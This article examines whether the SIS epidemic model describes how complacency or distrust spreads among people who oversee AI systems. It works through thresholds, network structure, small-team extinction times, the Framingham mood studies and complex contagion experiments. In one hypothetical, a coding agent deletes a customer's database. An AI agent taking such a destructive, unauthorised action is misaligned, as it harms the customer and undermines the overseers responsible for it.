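# Does the SIS epidemic model predict how complacency or distrust spreads among people who oversee AI?

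## The SIS model and what it would mean for a team overseeing AI

The susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model mathematically describes infections that people can catch, lose and catch again, such as the common cold. It divides a population into susceptible and infected people and tracks the movement between the two groups. Epidemiologists developed such models for disease, and other researchers have since applied them to rumours, habits and opinions. The question is whether the SIS model also predicts how complacency or distrust spreads among overseers, the people whose job includes checking an AI system's output or actions and stepping in when they are wrong. An overseer may be an engineer who reviews code written by an AI agent, or a doctor who confirms or dismisses the abnormalities an AI system flags. Many overseers work in teams, where they see and hear what their colleagues think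 of the system.

No known study has fitted the SIS model to a team that oversees AI, so any answer has to draw on evidence from related areas. Using that evidence requires knowing what the model would predict for such a team.

### When an overseer counts as infected

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, usually after the system has been right for a while. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An engineer who has forty AI-written changes to review and a deadline for their own work is in this situation. To track complacency, a team would record the share of outputs that each person approves without checking.

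A very reliable system on a low-stakes task may warrant only spot checks, so approving an output unchecked is not complacency in itself. Identifying complacency requires a standard for how much checking is enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes one for a flight simulation. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between tasks and finds the way with the lowest penalty. Participants who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty. An AI oversight team could set a minimum share of outputs to check, based on the system's known error rate and the harm a missed error would cause. An overseer would then count as infected with complacency in any week they checked less than that minimum.

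Distrust is an expectation that the system will fail or mislead. It shows in the share of correct outputs that a person rejects or redoes by hand. Rejecting wrong outputs doesn't count, because that is part of the job. Unlike complacency, distrust can be well founded. If an AI system has started to invent citations, distrust that spreads through a team may be accurate, and a colleague who "recovers" from it may be making a mistake. Complacency and distrust also need separate rates of spread and recovery, since one person can have both. For example, an engineer might approve routine changes without checking them and reject every security fix.

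Behaviour is only an indirect sign of attitude. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish two kinds of inappropriate reliance (how people use a system's output). Misuse is relying on automation where its critical assumptions do not hold, and disuse is rejecting what it can do. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance, particularly when a system is too complex to understand completely, but a person's reliance may not match their trust. An overseer who distrusts a system may approve its output unchecked for lack of time, and would then look complacent in a record of approvals. A study of distrust therefore needs to ask people what they expect of the system as well as count what they reject.

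The SIS model also requires each person to be in one of two states, whereas Lee and See caution that reliance is often a matter of degree. A cut-off creates two states, but it can also produce false changes between them. Suppose the minimum is to check half of all outputs, and an engineer usually checks about half. Ordinary variation will move the engineer back and forth across the cut-off, and the team will record infections and recoveries even though the engineer's habit hasn't changed and nothing has spread. A stricter definition of infection, such as three weeks in a row below the minimum, would remove some of these false changes.

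### The SIS equation

Daniel Bernoulli published the first mathematical treatment of a disease's spread in 1760, and William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick gave the subject its modern form in 1927. Models in this tradition divide a population into compartments and set the rates at which people move between them. The best-known version has a compartment for people who have recovered and become immune. The SIS model leaves this out, so people who recover can catch the infection again at once. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, describe how researchers applied these models to information, cultural norms and social behaviour. They note that the mechanisms differ from case to case but the equations are often similar. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a review of how opinions spread, includes the SIS model among its tools. These uses are a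 good reason to try the model on overseers, but they are not evidence that it fits them.

Let i be the share of a team that is infected, so that 1 − i is the share still susceptible. The transmission rate β is the number of people whom one infected person would infect per week if everyone else were susceptible. In fact only a share 1 − i of that person's contacts are susceptible, so each infected person causes β(1 − i) new infections a week. All the infected people together therefore add βi(1 − i) to the infected share. The recovery rate γ is the rate at which an infected person returns to the susceptible state, and recoveries subtract γi. The change in the infected share is the difference:

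di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

When very few people are infected, 1 − i is close to 1 and the equation reduces to di/dt ≈ (β − γ)i. The infected share then grows exponentially if β exceeds γ and shrinks if β is less than γ. Epidemiologists call the ratio β/γ the reproduction number, R0. An infection lasts 1/γ weeks on average, so R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects before recovering when everyone else is susceptible. The epidemic threshold is R0 = 1. Below it, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and the infection dies out.

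Above the threshold, growth slows as susceptible people become scarcer. It stops when infections and recoveries balance, that is, when β(1 − i) = γ, which gives a lasting level of

i = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 1/R0

The infected share returns to this lasting level after any disturbance that leaves at least one person infected, because more people become infected than recover when the share is below the level, and more recover than become infected when it is above.

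Suppose that complacency spreads through a large department with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per week. A complacent overseer stays complacent for five weeks on average and converts two colleagues in that time, so R0 = 2 and the lasting level is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. At that level, 10% of the department becomes complacent each week (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) and another 10% recovers (0.2 × 0.5). If 2% are complacent at the start, the equation gives about 12% after ten weeks, 35% after twenty and 47% after thirty.

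If the department halves the contact through which complacency spreads, for example by hiding each reviewer's decisions from the others until all have decided, β falls to 0.2, R0 falls to 1 and the lasting level falls to zero. The decline is slow because R0 is exactly at the threshold. Starting from 50%, complacency drops to 25% after ten weeks and 10% after forty. With a quarter of the original contact, it would drop to about 14% after ten weeks and under 1% after forty. The lasting level depends only on the ratio of β to γ, so a manager could also bring it to zero by doubling the recovery rate, perhaps with audits that show people what they have missed.

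The lasting level rises smoothly from zero as R0 passes 1. It is 9% at R0 = 1.1, 33% at 1.5 and 75% at 4. *Opinion Dynamics* describes this as a continuous transition, in which persistence becomes more fragile as R0 falls towards 1. The SIS equation cannot produce a jump from almost no complacency in a team to a great deal of it after a small rise in contact.

### Who talks to whom

The equation treats the team as well mixed, with everyone equally likely to meet everyone else. Real teams have structure, and the threshold depends on it. If infection passes only along ties between particular pairs of people, the threshold for τ, the transmission rate per tie divided by γ, is roughly 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the contact network's adjacency matrix.

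That eigenvalue can be found by giving each person a positive score, chosen so that the scores of each person's contacts add up to the same multiple of that person's own score. The multiple is the largest eigenvalue, and it measures how strongly the network as a whole can keep an infection circulating. In a team of ten people who all talk to each other, everyone can have a score of 1. The scores of each person's nine contacts then add up to 9, so the eigenvalue is 9. If the team is instead a supervisor and nine staff who talk only to the supervisor, the supervisor can have a score of 3 and each member of staff a score of 1. The scores of the supervisor's contacts add up to 9, which is three times 3, and each staff member's only contact has a score of 3, which is three times 1, so the eigenvalue is 3.

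The thresholds are therefore 1/9, or 0.11, for the team in which everyone talks, and 1/3, or 0.33, for the team built around a supervisor. With the recovery rate of 0.2 a week, complacency that passes along each tie at 0.04 a week has τ = 0.2, which is between the two thresholds. In the fully connected team, R0 is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, and complacency would settle at about 44%. In the supervisor's team it would die out, because each of the supervisor's episodes leads, on average, to roughly a quarter of another one. A complacent person has a one-in-six chance of infecting a given contact before recovering (0.2 divided by 1.2), so a complacent supervisor infects about 1.5 of the nine staff, and each of those has a one-in-six chance of passing complacency back.

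Splitting the fully connected team into two shifts of five that never meet would also work. Each shift has an eigenvalue of 4 and therefore a threshold of 0.25, so a state with τ = 0.2 dies out.

The rule is better at ruling out a lasting epidemic than at predicting one. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (Van Mieghem, 2014) shows that 1 over the largest eigenvalue is a lower bound on the true threshold. Long-lasting mass infection cannot take hold if τ stays below this bound, but the infection may still die out if τ is a little above it. The bound is very close for fully connected groups and looser for a hub with spokes. For large hubs, *Susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on the complete graph and the star graph* (Cator and Van Mieghem, 2013) shows that the real threshold exceeds the simple formula by a factor that grows slowly with the number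 of spokes, so a supervisor's team is somewhat safer than 1/3 suggests. Big organisations in which a few people have an enormous number of contacts may be less safe. *Opinion Dynamics* reports that in idealised networks of this kind the threshold vanishes and any transmission rate can cause an epidemic. Those results are for networks of unlimited size, however, and Van Mieghem points out that every finite network has a threshold above zero.

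### Why small teams differ

The SIS equation treats the infected share as a smooth quantity, a fair approximation for thousands of people. In a team of six, the number infected changes by one at a time, and chance determines whether the next event is an infection or a recovery. If the number reaches zero, it stays there because nobody is left to pass the state on. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues stress that every finite population eventually reaches zero, even when R0 is far above 1. The time this takes differs between teams.

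van de Bovenkamp and Van Mieghem (2015), in *Survival time of the susceptible-infected-susceptible infection process on a graph*, derived the exact average time for a group of N people who are all in contact and all start infected. Time here is in average recovery periods, so that each infected person recovers at rate 1 and infects each susceptible colleague at rate τ. Let x(j) be the average number of times that the count of infected people falls from j to j − 1. The final recovery happens exactly once, so x(1) = 1. For the other values, note that the count starts at the top and finishes at zero, so it must fall from j + 1 to j once more than it rises from j to j + 1. While j people are infected, there are N − j susceptible colleagues for each of them to infect, so rises happen (N − j)τ times as often as falls. This gives

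x(j+1) = x(j)(N − j)τ + 1

When j people are infected, recoveries occur at rate j, so the team spends an average of x(j)/j recovery periods with j infected. Summing this over j from 1 to N gives the mean time to extinction. In a team of six, each person has five contacts, so if R0 = 2, τ = 2/5 = 0.4.

| People infected, j | x(j) | Time spent there, x(j)/j |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 × 5 × 0.4 + 1 = 3 | 1.50 |
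| 3 | 3 × 4 × 0.4 + 1 = 5.8 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 5.8 × 3 × 0.4 + 1 = 7.96 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 7.96 × 2 × 0.4 + 1 = 7.37 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 7.37 × 1 × 0.4 + 1 = 3.95 | 0.66 |
| Total | | 8.55 |

The mean time to extinction is about 8.6 recovery periods. If an episode of complacency lasts five weeks on average, the whole team is free of it after an average of about 43 weeks, although the equation for a large population predicts a lasting level of 50%. The calculation above divides each person's contacts by N − 1. *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, by Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, divides them by N, which gives 6.6 recovery periods for six people. This choice makes no difference in large populations.

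Team size matters a great deal above the threshold and very little below it. The same recursion gives these mean extinction times, again in recovery periods and with everyone infected at the start:

| Team size | R0 = 0.5 | R0 = 1 | R0 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| 12 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 26 |
| 24 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 192 |

If each recovery period lasts five weeks, the bottom right-hand figure is more than eighteen years. Doering and colleagues show that extinction time grows with the logarithm of population size below the threshold, with its square root at the threshold, and exponentially above the threshold. *Learn to Vaccinate* (2025) gives the below-threshold result for networks of any shape. The expected extinction time grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of people if the transmission rate per tie, divided by the recovery rate, is less than 1 over the largest eigenvalue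 of the network's adjacency matrix.

The row for six people shows no visible break at R0 = 1. A researcher who watched one small team lose its complacency after half a year could not tell whether R0 had been above or below 1. Testing for a threshold requires large groups or many small ones.

Chance matters even more when the state starts with one person. With R0 = 2 in the team of six, a lone complacent overseer has a one-in-three chance of recovering before influencing anybody. *Stochastic Time to Extinction of an SIQS Epidemic Model with Quiescence* (2025) shows that in a large population, a single case leads to a major outbreak with probability 1 − 1/R0, which is one half at R0 = 2. How long the state lasts also depends on who has it first. In *Epidemic extinction in networks*, Holme and Tupikina (2018) calculated exact extinction times for all 12,110 connected networks of three to eight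 people. The smallest example is a line of three, which could be a supervisor with two staff. When the transmission rate per tie equals the recovery rate, their formulas give a mean extinction time of 2.07 recovery periods if the person in the middle is infected first and 1.80 if one of the others is.

### Six predictions

Predictions 1, 3, 4 and 5 below are assumptions about individuals that the SIS equation rests on. Predictions 2 and 6 are consequences for the whole team. All six apply separately to complacency and to distrust, so a prediction could hold for one but not the other.

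1. Nobody changes without contact. If i = 0 the equation gives no change at all, so a team with no complacent members stays vigilant for ever, and so does an overseer who works alone. This looks doubtful for complacency from the start, because heavy workload can lower checking in people who never see a colleague's work. Modellers can add a spontaneous rate, a, at which people change by themselves; Van Mieghem (2020) cites work by Hill and colleagues that did so for happiness.

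2. There is a threshold. Reducing contact should do more than reduce complacency or distrust in proportion. In the example with γ = 0.2, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 takes the lasting level from 50% to 33%, lowering it to 0.25 takes it to 20%, and at 0.2 the state disappears although contact continues.

3. Each contact adds an independent risk. Holme and Tupikina state the rule for ties: the infection rates from several infected neighbours add up. If one distrustful colleague gives an overseer a 10% chance of becoming distrustful in a given week, two give 19% and three give 27%. The second colleague never adds more than the first did. If people usually held out against one colleague and gave way to three, the spread would be a complex contagion and the SIS equation would be the wrong one.

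4. Recovery runs at a constant rate, whatever colleagues do. With γ = 0.2, about 18% of complacent overseers recover within a week, and 37% are still complacent after five weeks. A person who has been complacent for three months is as likely to recover next week as one who became complacent yesterday, and it makes no difference whether the people at the neighbouring desks are vigilant. A good deal of practical advice hangs on this. If vigilant colleagues do in fact pull people back, then separating a team to stop complacency from spreading also cuts off one of the ways in which it ends.

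5. Recovery leaves no memory. Consider an engineer who stopped checking an AI agent's code, let a serious fault through and went back to careful review. In the SIS model this engineer is exactly as likely to slip again as someone who never slipped. The experience might in reality give some protection, as immunity does after measles. It might also do the reverse, if months without checking have cost the engineer the skill that checking requires.

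6. The long-run level does not depend on the starting level. With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, a department that starts with 2% of its people complacent and one that starts with 90% both end up near 50%. The only exception is a department that starts at zero. A lasting difference between otherwise identical teams, one of which went through a scandal about its AI system and one of which did not, would be hysteresis, meaning that the resting state depends on history. Agreement with this prediction is weak evidence for contagion, however. If overseers never influenced each other, and each became complacent spontaneously at 0.2 a week and recovered at 0.2 a week, the department would also settle at 50% from any starting point.

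## Moods in the Framingham study, where people also change without contact

*Emotions as Infectious Diseases in a Large Social Network* (Hill, Rand and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt to fit an SIS-type model to a state of mind. It uses mood data from a Massachusetts heart study to estimate how fast people became content or discontented, and how much this depended on the moods of the people around them. Because a person can become unhappy without meeting anyone unhappy, Hill and colleagues added the spontaneous rate, a, to the SIS model and called the result the SISa model.

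### Contentment and discontent at two examinations

The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 and later enrolled most of the first participants' children and the children's spouses. Hill and colleagues studied this second generation, whose members have a medical examination every few years. At the examinations around 1997 and 2000, they also answered 20 questions about how often in a week they had certain feelings, on a scale from 0 (rarely) to 3 (most of the time).

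People counted as content only if they gave the top answer to all four positive questions, about feeling as good as other people, being hopeful, being happy and enjoying life. They counted as discontented if their total score was above 16 out of 60, where a high score means frequent negative feelings and few positive ones. That level is less severe than clinical depression. Fewer than one person in a thousand met both definitions, and those who met neither counted as neutral.

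The information about contacts came from handwritten sheets that the study's staff kept for tracing participants who moved away, which Christakis and Fowler later computerised (*Social Contagion Theory*, 2011). The sheets recorded close relatives, workplaces, home addresses and usually one close friend, so they covered families much more fully than friendships.

Hill and colleagues counted how many people made each possible change between the two examinations:

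| Mood around 1997 | Content around 2000 | Neutral around 2000 | Discontented around 2000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 915 | 269 | 42 | 1,226 |
| Neutral | 221 | 214 | 50 | 485 |
| Discontented | 40 | 55 | 71 | 166 |

More than a third of these 1,877 people changed category, yet the number who were discontented hardly moved, from 166 to 163.

To separate spontaneous from social change, Hill and colleagues took the neutral people and plotted the chance of becoming content against the number of content contacts each person had at the first examination. The height of the fitted line at zero contacts gives the spontaneous rate, and its slope gives the transmission rate per contact. Both have to be divided by the time between examinations, which was about two and a half years judging by the published figures. Discontent received the same treatment. The annual rates were:

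| Rate per year | Contentment | Discontent |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, a | 0.18 | 0.040 |
| Transmission per contact, β | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Recovery to neutral, γ | 0.088 | 0.13 |
| Direct change to the opposite mood | 0.009 | 0.07 |

A neutral person with no discontented contacts had about a 4% chance of becoming discontented in a year, and one discontented contact doubled it to 8%. A content contact had a smaller proportional effect, raising the chance of becoming content from 18% to 20%. The table includes the last row because more people went from one extreme to the other between examinations than two separate changes could explain. Adding the last two rows gives the total rate at which people left each mood, 0.097 per year for contentment and 0.20 for discontent. These rates correspond to the average durations Hill and colleagues report, about 10 years for contentment and 5 for discontent.

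The spontaneous rates are much more certain than the transmission rates. Each transmission rate has a standard deviation of half its own size, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. Contact between people in different moods was rare in the data. Of the 1,226 content people, 85 had one discontented contact on record and two people had two such contacts. With so few cases, the study can hardly show whether a second contact adds as much risk as the first, as prediction 3 requires.

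Even if the estimates are taken at face value, neither mood spreads fast enough to persist in this network through contact alone. A discontented person stays discontented for about five years and passes the mood to each neutral contact at a rate of 0.04 a year, or about 0.2 times per episode, so they would need five neutral contacts to produce one new case. Contentment lasts twice as long and spreads half as fast, so a contented person would also need five. The Framingham records list only about three contacts per person, including those who aren't neutral. Both moods persist because people also develop them without contact.

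### The SISa equation

The SISa model raises each susceptible person's rate of infection from βi to a + βi and leaves recovery as it was, so the infected share changes at the rate

di/dt = (a + βi)(1 − i) − γi

At the resting level the right-hand side is zero. Multiplying it out gives

βi² + (a + γ − β)i − a = 0

and the positive solution of this quadratic is

i = [β − a − γ + √((β − a − γ)² + 4aβ)] / 2β

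If β is zero, the equation simplifies to a(1 − i) = γi, and the resting level is a/(a + γ). With γ = 1 and a = 0.1, that is about 9%. Raising β to 0.5 increases the level to about 15%. In the SIS model, the same β would have no lasting effect, because it is half the threshold for an infection to persist.

The spontaneous rate removes the threshold. When nobody is infected, di/dt equals a, so the infected share rises from zero however small β is. When everyone is infected, di/dt equals −γ, so the share falls. It therefore settles somewhere in between for every value of β, as these resting levels for γ = 1 show:

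| β | a = 0 (SIS model) | a = 0.01 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 35% | 42% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 54% |

The model still has something like a threshold when a is very small compared with γ. In the middle column, a manager who cut contact by two-thirds, from β = 1.5 to β = 0.5, would reduce complacency from 35% to 2%. At a = 0.1, the same cut would still leave 15% of people complacent. The moods in Framingham were even further from having a threshold, since a was about twice γ for contentment and about a third of γ for discontent.

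If a is positive, complacency also eventually returns to a small team after its last complacent member recovers. If a is 0.1 per recovery period, a team of six produces a new case after an average of 1/(6 × 0.1), or about 1.7, recovery periods. With episodes of five weeks, that would be about eight weeks.

### Obesity, and the size of the social part

*Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks* (Hill, Rand and colleagues, 2010) applied the same method to obesity in the same cohort, using seven examinations over 30 years. For the latest interval, it estimated yearly rates of a = 0.019, β = 0.005 per obese contact and γ = 0.043. R0 was about 0.35, so obesity would die out if it spread only by contact.

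In the model, obesity would settle at 42% of the population if the latest rates of becoming obese continued, against about 35% with no transmission between people. Halving the transmission rate would lower the level by about 3 percentage points, and halving the spontaneous rate would lower it by about 15. An AI oversight team with rates in similar proportion would do better to address the causes of complacency in each person, such as workload, before reducing contact between colleagues.

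Hill and colleagues also checked their straight-line method. The number of non-obese contacts had no significant effect on whether a person became obese, so the result was not just due to some people having more contacts. Neither obese nor non-obese contacts affected whether obese people lost weight, which agrees with prediction 4, that recovery doesn't depend on others. Recovery from the two moods also fitted this prediction of the SISa model. Alcohol did not fit, because drinking and abstaining each spread to people in the other state. If checking an AI system's work is like abstaining from alcohol, vigilant overseers would help complacent colleagues become vigilant again.

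### Similar friends and shared surroundings

According to these estimates, a person is more likely to enter a state when certain contacts are already in it. Critics have argued that influence is only one possible reason.

One alternative is homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and who then both gain weight because of their injuries. Someone who didn't know about the injuries might think one student's weight gain had caused the other's.

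Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that studying people who were already friends and accounting for their earlier states is not enough to identify contagion. Suppose that pessimists tend to befriend each other and are also more likely to become discontented. If Ben is discontented in 1997, he is probably a pessimist. His friend Anna is then probably one too, so she is more likely than average to be discontented by 2000. Ben's mood predicts Anna's later mood even though it has had no effect on her. Accounting for Anna's own mood in 1997 does not solve this, because she could be a pessimist and still be in a neutral mood on one occasion. To remove the problem, researchers have to measure the hidden trait, or at least the part of it that affects either friendship or mood.

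Shalizi and Thomas also simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. Each person's outcome depended on a hidden trait, and people with similar traits were more likely to be connected. In a regression on the simulated data, friends' earlier outcomes still predicted a person's later outcome. The link was also stronger from a friend whom the person named than from someone who named that person, a pattern that Christakis and Fowler had treated as a sign of influence in earlier work on the Framingham network.

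Christakis and Fowler found that a person's risk of obesity rose by 57% if a friend they had named became obese, but by only 13% if the friend had named them and they had not named the friend. They reasoned that shared surroundings could not explain the difference, because these would affect both people equally, whoever named whom. Lyons (2010), in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, replies that the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart, with 95% ranges of 6% to 123% and roughly −28% to 68%. He adds that we would expect the same pattern without influence. If people name whoever is most like them, or whoever lives nearest, then the person Anna names is more like her, or lives nearer, than most of the people who name her.

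Shared surroundings are the other possible explanation. A factory closure can make two neighbours unhappy even if they never speak. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* describes a test by the economists Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, who found that acne and headaches appeared to spread between friends in a national survey of American school pupils. They then adjusted for differences between schools, which removes the effect of anything all the pupils at a school have in common. The apparent influence shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. By Lyons's account, Christakis and Fowler replied that their critics' results were statistically insignificant in any case, and supported their own method with a simulation.

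Hill and colleagues have a partial defence against both confounds. They relate the contacts' state at one examination to a later change, so friendships that form because two people are already in the same state don't count as contagion. An event that makes two friends unhappy between the same two examinations doesn't count either, because neither friend was discontented at the start. But if a factory lays off one friend in 1996 and the other in 1998, discontent would appear in their data to pass from the first to the second. They also concede that hidden homophily may be impossible to distinguish from contagion without experiments. Christakis and Fowler concede something similar about their own models, though they point out that the same methods find no spread for some things, such as health screening.

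In the obesity study, Hill and colleagues tested whether contagion alone could explain how obese people cluster. Links between obese people were 1.30 times as common as chance would produce, and their model predicted 1.33. The match is close, but it does not rule out homophily, which can produce clusters of any size. There was no such match for discontent. Big Think's *Emotions Are Contagious* quotes Alison Hill as saying that the clusters of sadness were much larger than contagion would produce and that "Something else is going on." Homophily and shared misfortune are obvious possible explanations.

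Stronger evidence of influence comes from events that reach only one of two friends. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used data from millions of Facebook users to show that rainfall changed the emotional content of people's posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was not raining. The rain was not part of those friends' surroundings, and it did not create the friendships. But the study measured what people wrote, not the long-lasting moods that Hill and colleagues had in mind.

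The Framingham work is therefore convincing evidence that moods change spontaneously, but much weaker evidence that they spread through contact. If some of the apparent transmission is really due to homophily (people befriending others like themselves) or shared surroundings, the true transmission rate β is lower than estimated and the spontaneous rate a matters even more.

### Overseers who use the same AI system

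Mood is closer to distrust, which is also an attitude, than to complacency, which is a way of behaving. Experiments have produced complacency in people who monitor a machine alone, so a model of complacency needs a rate for change without contact at least as much as a model of discontent does. The Framingham rates should not be used for either distrust or complacency, because they describe general moods that last for years among friends and relatives.

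The problem of shared surroundings does apply to overseers, and it is worse for them because a team watches a single AI system, while Framingham's residents had different jobs, marriages and illnesses. If a coding agent goes two months without a serious error, every engineer who reviews its work has the same reason to check less. If it deletes a customer's database and the company circulates a report, they all have the same reason to distrust it. Either event could change the whole team's attitude at once, without any member influencing another.

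A calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a company has many teams of ten, each with its own AI system, and overseers never influence each other. In half of the teams, the system runs smoothly and each vigilant overseer has a 30% chance of becoming complacent each week. In the other half, the system often makes visible errors and the chance is 5%. In both groups, each complacent overseer has a 20% chance of recovering each week. The share of overseers who are complacent then settles at 60% in the first group (0.3/0.5) and 20% in the second (0.05/0.25). A vigilant overseer has an average of 5.4 complacent teammates in the first group and 1.8 in the second.

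If an analyst pooled all the teams and fitted a straight line, as Hill and colleagues did, each complacent colleague would appear to add 4.4 percentage points to an overseer's weekly risk, and an overseer with no complacent colleagues would appear to have a risk of only 0.2%. Since everyone has nine colleagues, the analyst would report that β is about 0.4 a week and a is almost zero, which with γ = 0.2 gives an R0 of about 2. The analyst would therefore attribute nearly all of the complacency to contagion, although all of it in this company is spontaneous. The company might then hide reviewers' decisions from one another, which would not reduce complacency.

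Comparing overseers only with others in the same team, as Cohen-Cole and Fletcher did with schools, would correct the error here, because everyone in a team faces the same risk. This comparison would not be enough if a system's reliability changed from month to month. A long run of successes would make some members complacent before others, and the early ones would seem to have infected the late ones. Distrust can also seem to spread between overseers after a failure if some read the report on Monday and others on Thursday.

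Homophily may come more from staffing than from friendship. A manager who assigns the most sceptical reviewers to the riskiest changes creates a group whose members distrust the system for reasons that predate the group.

Distrust raises a further difficulty because an overseer may learn about a failure from a colleague. An engineer who comes to distrust the agent after hearing at lunch that it deleted a database has changed through contact, whereas one who reads the same news in the company's report has not. Separating the team would delay the first engineer's distrust but not the second's. To tell the two routes apart, much as Coviello and colleagues did with rain, a company could look for a failure that only some overseers saw and check whether distrust then rose among colleagues who had not seen it or read about it.

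## Health behaviour in online networks, where one contact is often not enough

The Framingham participants chose their own friends, so homophily could be mistaken for influence. Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, removed this problem by randomly assigning contacts among strangers on the internet. A health behaviour spread further and faster in the kind of network where a simple contagion, such as the one in the SIS model, should spread more slowly.

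### A health forum in two kinds of network

Centola recruited 1,528 people from health-interest websites. Each created an anonymous profile and received a fixed set of six or eight "health buddies", whom they could not contact directly. Centola tracked who registered for a forum where people could find and rate online health resources. Only participants could find or use the forum, so they could hear of it only through their buddies. Whenever someone registered, each of their buddies received an email invitation, so a person with three registered buddies received three emails.

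Centola randomly assigned participants to one of two kinds of network. In the clustered network, many of a person's buddies were also buddies of one another. He made the random network by rewiring these ties, so that everyone kept the same number of buddies but a person's buddies were rarely connected to each other. Each of the six trials had one network of each kind, and the networks had 98, 128 or 144 members. Every trial began with invitations from one randomly chosen member and ran for three weeks.

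On average, 54% of members registered in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones. The behaviour also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks, which had about one new registration an hour, compared with one every four hours in the random networks.

Simple contagion predicts the opposite order. Suppose each invitation has an independent 20% chance of persuading someone. Two invitations to different people then produce 0.4 registrations on average, but two to the same person produce only 0.36, because the second is wasted if the first has already worked. In a random network, more of the invitations go to people who have not yet had one, and the behaviour soon reaches distant parts of the network. If people need two invitations before they register, the order reverses, because two invitations produce a registration only when they go to the same person.

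Centola also found that individuals were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after one, and a third raised the likelihood again by a smaller amount. Further invitations had no significant effect, possibly because few people received that many. This is weaker evidence against simple contagion than the difference between the networks, because simple contagion could also make people more likely to register after a second invitation. If the first invitation still had some influence when the second arrived, people would have two independent chances to register instead of one. Shamsaddini and Rahimian (2025) suggest in *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy* that comparisons between clustered and random networks may be some of the strongest evidence for complex contagion.

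The experiment also shows that not everyone needed two contacts. Each trial started with a single person, so nobody could receive a second invitation until somebody had registered after the first, yet the forum still spread. Shamsaddini and Rahimian note that other studies cited in favour of complex contagion also found substantial adoption after one contact.

People who received more invitations also used the forum more afterwards. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one invitation ever came back, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. If complacency worked this way, an overseer who picked it up from three colleagues would stay complacent for longer than one who picked it up from one. That would contradict prediction 4, that everyone recovers at the same constant rate. But the experiment did not measure recovery itself, because registering was a single step that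 nobody had to keep up.

Members of an AI oversight team know each other, talk, and see the AI system's output for themselves, whereas Centola's participants were anonymous and could learn about the forum only through their contacts. This restriction kept the spontaneous rate at zero, so the experiment cannot test prediction 1. Registering for the forum was also easy and broke no rule. Centola expected harder behaviours, such as dieting, to need more social reinforcement.

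### Thresholds and independent risks

The idea that people wait for others to act first is older than the experiment. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person does it too. The best-known example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for rioting run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and the two of them bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only the first person riots.

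Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer people's dispositions from what a group does. Two departments of reviewers could be almost identical, yet one person might skip a slow security check in the first while everyone skips it in the second. The SIS equation cannot produce a jump like this. Granovetter also doubted that "contagion" was the right word, since people in his model respond to everyone they have seen act, not just the most recent person.

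Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, brought thresholds into the study of networks. They call a contagion complex if a person must have contact with at least two sources before changing. A colleague who complains about an AI system every day for a week provides five exposures but is still one source. In a simple contagion only the exposures count, and the chance of infection after E exposures is 1 − (1 − P)^E, where P is the chance from each. The difference is easy to see with one exposure from each contact:

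| Contacts who have changed | Independent 20% risk from each | Threshold of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 100% |
| 3 | 49% | 100% |

Prediction 3 requires the pattern in the middle column. With the threshold, the first contact adds nothing and the second adds everything.

How to separate teams depends on which of the two patterns applies. Suppose two shifts of overseers share one engineer, and everyone else on the first shift has stopped checking test results. If this is a simple contagion, the engineer can pick up the habit on the first shift and pass it on to the second. If everyone has a threshold of two contacts, the engineer will still pick it up, but nobody else on the second shift will, because they have only one contact with the habit. Centola and Macy call the ties between two groups a bridge and argue that complex contagions need wide bridges, made of several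 ties.

This conclusion depends on how strictly people follow their thresholds. According to *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018), ties to distant parts of a network speed up the spread of a behaviour if people sometimes adopt it before reaching their threshold. A single engineer shared between teams could therefore still spread complacency or distrust, even if most people adopt it only after seeing it in a second colleague.

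### Adding group reinforcement to the SIS model

A model can combine thresholds with recovery. *Simplicial models of social contagion* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2018) keeps the SIS model's infection between pairs of people and adds infection within groups of three. When two members of a group are infected, they can together infect the third at an extra rate. This represents the difference between hearing an opinion from two colleagues separately and being the only person in a meeting with them who disagrees.

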